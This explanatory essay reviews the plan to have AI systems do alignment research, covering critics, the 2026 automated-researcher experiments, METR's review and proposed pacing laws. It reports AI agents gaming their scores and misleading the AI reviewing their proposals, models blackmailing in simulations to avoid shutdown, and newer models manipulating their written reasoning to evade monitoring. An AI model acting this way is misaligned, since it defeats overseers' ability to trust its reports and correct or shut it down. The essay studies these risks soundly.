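The early evidence for AI-assisted review came from OpenAI's 2022 experiment with model-written criticisms. Leike was surprised by how strong the result was, given that the model wasn't superhuman and the task wasn't hard for people. For the same reasons, the experiment is weak evidence about whether assistance would work on research that people struggle to judge.

In January 2026, Leike, by then at Anthropic, reported less encouraging results on difficult work. He wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that his team had not made much progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which lack clear right answers, even though its research on AI-assisted oversight had focused on them for much of 2025. The team didn't really know why. Its best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which it had reliable answers did not benefit from reasoning, so its methods had little to improve. If that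 is right, the result is partly due to the available tests, but it also means the team had no good demonstration that assisted review works where the plan most needs it.

Leike agreed that automated alignment research is a hard fuzzy task, but he thought developers could avoid this problem by focusing on research with measurable results. One measure is the "performance gap recovered". Suppose a weak supervisor gets 60% of answers right, and a stronger model gets 80% right when developers train it on correct answers. If the stronger model gets 75% right after training only on the weak supervisor's answers, it has recovered three quarters of the gap. An AI could try many training methods and look for the highest score. But someone has to know the correct answers to calculate the score, so a high score does not guarantee that a method will work on questions whose answers nobody knows.

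Leike also suggested letting AIs try many ideas and repeat the most interesting results several times. One reader objected that copies of the same model, or closely related models, tend to make the same mistakes. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes and criticize each other. The reader added that research involves small judgments throughout, from how to organize the code to which patterns to report, so people can't check them all separately. Shared mistakes matter a great deal for assisted review, because a human reviewer may not notice a mistake that the AI researcher and the AI assistant both make.

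Leike expected human alignment researchers to be able to understand the work of a human-level AI researcher, since it would be in their own field. But he and his colleague Evan Hubinger said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that the hardest problem, overseeing systems smarter than people, was still ahead.

### The cost of checking

Some critics reject the plan on more general grounds. They say a company that leaves alignment to AI is admitting that it cannot solve the problem and is betting everyone's survival on an untried method. Carlsmith also thought the plan could easily fail, but he found the alternatives no more comforting. He did not want to count on alignment being easy or on a long global pause.

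Simon Lermen made more specific objections in *Why I don’t believe superalignment will work* (2025). He argued that nobody had agreed on what the AI researchers would do, and that AIs could give misleading accounts of what goes on inside a model, because they can game the existing measures of a good explanation. He also compared alignment to an excavation site, where AI might clear a lot of sand (problems that only need hard work) and then hit bedrock that only a genius could break through.

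One reader agreed with Lermen's conclusion but thought most of his arguments did not address the best version of the plan, in which a company with a lead over its competitors makes a serious effort. This reader thought the better argument was that telling good research from bad takes a great deal of expert labor, both to train the AI and to check its work. The reader had found AI help with proofs annoying because the mistakes were hard to spot, and doubted that the plan would speed up research more than threefold. It might even slow research down if reviewers missed mistakes. Another reader expected new tools, such as probes for signs of error in a model's internal activity, to make checking much faster.

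Checking takes much less time per good proposal when more of the AI's proposals are good. Suppose that each of the 1,000 proposals in the earlier example takes 12 hours to review, like a NeurIPS paper. Reviewers would spend 12,000 hours to accept 9 good proposals, or about 1,300 hours for each, which is more than Leike's minimum estimate for writing a paper. If 100 of the 1,000 were good, reviewers would spend about 130 hours for each good proposal they accepted. AI assistants could reduce these hours by rejecting bad proposals before a person read them, but only if people could trust the assistants' judgment.

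## Have useful AIs arrived before dangerous ones, and is there time to use them?

Ladish doubted that people would have much time to check an AI's research. He thought it highly unlikely that anyone could build an assistant that helped with alignment research but not with AI research in general. If an AI helped OpenAI's alignment team with interpretability, the rest of the company could use the same AI to reach AGI sooner.

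He also expected little time to pass between the first AIs able to help with a science as immature as alignment and the first superhuman ones. Alignment research probably requires an understanding of human values, of the engineering behind the largest models, and of how an AI under pressure to score well might get around its overseers. An AI could help with one of these and still be quite limited, but Ladish argued that an AI able to help with all of them would be very close to an AGI. The argument is strongest against relying on an AI to do nearly all of the research, which is what Leike wanted.

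### Research that takes years

Soares thought that some alignment research would take a long time however many people worked on it. In his simplified example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Large teams can share 900 of them, but the other 100 consist of four projects that each need 25 years of consecutive work. If AGI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 shareable person-years.

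A million copies of an AI researcher are like a million new employees, so they would not shorten the 25 years either. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person might cut them to two and a half. But if AI development also goes ten times as fast, 20 years of progress toward AGI will take only two. The plan therefore works only if AI speeds up alignment more than it speeds up AGI development.

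An essay from the research group Epoch AI suggests a limit on both kinds of research: a field can use only as much of the available effort as people and tools can divide up, coordinate and put back together. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents raises that limit.

Leike had conceded in March 2022 that a system similar to his MVP might speed up AI progress more than alignment. But he expected machine learning research to be automated anyway, as soon as models were capable enough. If so, building an alignment helper would not change the overall pace. Ladish found this a strange response. It is a reason to think the helper does no extra harm, but not that it will arrive early enough to help with alignment.

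### A four-year goal and no rule for stopping

In July 2023 OpenAI set a goal of solving the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years. It gave the job to a new Superalignment team, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Leike explained on AXRP that the team planned to build a trustworthy, roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

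Leike and Sutskever both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote, in a passage collected on the archive page *Jan Leike*, that the company seemed not to have delivered even a fraction of the promised computing power. Leike continued the work at Anthropic. The episode provides little evidence about whether the plan is technically possible, because OpenAI never tried it on the scale it had announced.

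Critics had warned that the company might not carry the plan out. Akash Wasil's review, *My thoughts on OpenAI’s alignment plan*, lists six things that have to go right and concludes that OpenAI had adequately discussed only one, building the assistant. OpenAI had not explained how it would decide when it was safe to move on to a more powerful assistant. At the time, about 100 of its researchers worked mainly on making AI more capable and about 30 on alignment. An assistant that tripled everyone's output could leave that ratio unchanged.

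Wasil also imagined how a well-meaning researcher might talk himself into going too far. The researcher would reason that the current model doubles the speed of alignment research, that a slightly bigger one might increase it tenfold, and that every model so far has been safe. Leike had hoped that automation would let his team ask for more computing power instead of asking colleagues to stop work they were excited about. Wasil replied that the team would still have to ask their colleagues to stop, since the same assistants would be speeding up the colleagues' work.

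*"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* (2023) argues that a company following such a plan must be ready to pause indefinitely before every new generation of AI. Employees left idle by a pause may fear for their jobs and press managers to continue, and those who disagree with it can take what they know to a competitor. The essay mentions a group of hospitals that reported far fewer serious safety failures after eight years of effort by management. Hospitals usually find out when they have harmed a patient, but an AI company might not notice that its newest model is dangerous.

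OpenAI still has a version of the plan. In the essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's current chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company's top priorities include building an automated AI researcher and working with it on alignment. He accepts that confidence in safety has to limit how fast companies scale up their AI, and says that OpenAI will hold back on its own if necessary. He does not say what result would make it do so.

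### AI agents as alignment researchers

Two experiments that Anthropic published in 2026 provide the best evidence that AIs can now do some of this research. In one, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weak one as the teacher. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for an AI smarter than they are. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap, the measure Leike favors. After five more days, the agents had recovered 97%. Their work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

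The methods did not always work in other settings. The best one recovered 94% of the gap on math but only 47% on coding, and it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries.

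*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers a wider range of problems. Its ten common failures include deception and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's false belief. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, and tried each method on a small model for about 30 minutes. The agents could see their scores and one another's results, and worked for up to 48 hours.

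The score was the geometric mean of the progress made on three to five tests. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap to a perfect result on three tests would score 40%, and one that made no progress on even one test would score zero. This made it hard to do well by exploiting one test. The researchers also rejected methods that copied answers from a stronger model or made the small model significantly worse at math, general knowledge or following instructions.

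The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, with the least for sycophancy and the most for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). They also worked on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers also proposed methods, after up to eight hours of work each. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea, and did so on all seven failures for which people had proposed one.

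That comparison favors the agents, because people could not test and revise their ideas, while each winning method was the best of roughly 150, so luck probably raised its score. But agents did no better when Chen and colleagues gave them a human idea to start from. This suggests that people may not be needed to choose the approach on problems like these, though people had still chosen the problems and the tests.

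In a test closer to bootstrapping, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, using about 2,400 examples. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% of the gap in the released Opus 4.8.

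This is impressive for such a small amount of data, but Sonnet had chosen its best attempt using the same automated audit that produced the 65%. The two models also had similar scores on a capability index (156 and 158), so the experiment shows little about aligning a much more capable successor. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

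A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the main experiment. Most of the cheating agents had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, but eight had tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their proposals. The monitor and the agents both ran on Opus 4.8, so the monitor may have missed tricks that the model is bad at recognizing. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that the monitor had caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning.

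*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of the paper with a more modest title, warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research. This limit matters because, as Bowkis and colleagues explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), people need a reliable estimate of the probability that the next AI will not be scheming before they build it. Producing this estimate involves tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong, so it is likely to contain undetected errors.

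### How much faster research has become

Success on selected problems does not show how much AI speeds up a whole research program. Leike gives a rough indication in *Alignment is not solved*. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and reading most of the records of model behavior that people used to read. Yet in an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers were willing to give up only 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If output is proportional to staff, this means they thought the tools made each person about 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive. Even if that figure has since grown severalfold, it is far below the hundredfold speedup that comes from automating 99% of the work.

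According to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company saw no significant acceleration in its own progress in AI development, and it attributed one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

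If DeepMind's October report was right, the acceleration Ladish feared had not yet begun at the company, and people had more time to use AI for alignment. Kavukcuoglu's remark suggests this may already be changing.

### How close the danger is

In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that this was true, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

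Together with the two experiments, this suggests that AIs became useful for some alignment research before they became dangerous. That counts against the strongest reading of OpenAI's 2022 concession, which is that no safe AI could help at all. But the margin of safety depends mostly on what the models can't yet do, so it will shrink as they improve unless the safeguards improve too.

The time between the arrival of useful AIs and dangerous ones may have shrunk already. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

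A model can be too dangerous to release and still be safe enough for a few researchers to use, because release gives criminals access to it and exposes it to many more situations. The reported trouble with containment is more worrying, since the plan requires researchers to use the model inside the company. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring the reasoning that its models write out before they act. Pachocki reports that this monitoring is becoming less dependable because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

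### Whether the hard part is still ahead

Leike was more optimistic in January 2026, when he wrote that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". He had been nervous early in 2025, because models trained heavily with reinforcement learning were lying, cheating on tests and blackmailing people in simulations to avoid being shut down. Fairly simple changes to training then worked very well. Starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the rate of blackmail and similar behavior fell to essentially zero in Anthropic's tests.

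In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike still aimed for an alignment MVP rather than an aligned superintelligence. He expected to reach it through many small improvements to existing models, which would let his team adjust its safeguards along the way. He admitted that this was still alignment "on easy mode" because people could understand what the models were doing.

Alexander called this the best hope in *Links For February 2026* (2026), but pointed out that it relies on two assumptions. Current models have to be deeply rather than superficially aligned, and there has to be a "golden middle" in which AIs are simple enough to align fully and smart enough to do useful research on superintelligence. The 2026 experiments do not establish that such a middle exists. Their agents were useful on problems with clear scores, but nobody has shown that those agents were fully aligned.

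Hubinger, Leike's colleague, also thinks that current models are mostly well aligned, but he argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that developers have not yet met the difficulties that worry him most. The misaligned models they have found were easy to catch, often because the models wrote down their bad intentions. He is most concerned about training AIs on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business. This rewards acquiring money and influence, and could produce an AI that fakes good behavior to protect its long-term goals. In early 2024 he put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem at 20% to 25%, and in 2025 he wrote that developers had done too little of this training to know whether it would be.

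Hubinger supports using AI to tackle the hard problems, but he does not want people to wait for it. If some of those problems appear before AI is good enough to help, people might have to solve them in order to align the automated researcher. He also warns that the AI might need a long time to find solutions, and that companies racing each other might not give it that time.

METR's review, which is more recent and more independent than Leike's account, supports Hubinger's caution. Leike would expect low rates of bad behavior in tests if alignment were going well, but Hubinger would also expect them before the hard problems appear.

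### Amodei's proposed wait

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation to gain more time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a law under which a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

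The wait bears on Ladish's objection that any AI able to help with alignment will also speed up AI development, because alignment would benefit first if a company could use its new model for alignment research during those months. A law would also give every company it covered the same delay, so a careful company would not fall behind its domestic competitors by waiting. But the wait would not make an already dangerous model safe to use internally.

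Two or three months may also be too short for the research that matters most. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because their agents could test an idea in 30 minutes, but some failures may only appear when an AI works on its own for days. Five agents that each needed three days per test would take 90 days to try 150 ideas, about as many as the agents tried for a typical failure in the August experiment. A company could run more agents at once, but that would not help with ideas that depend on earlier results.
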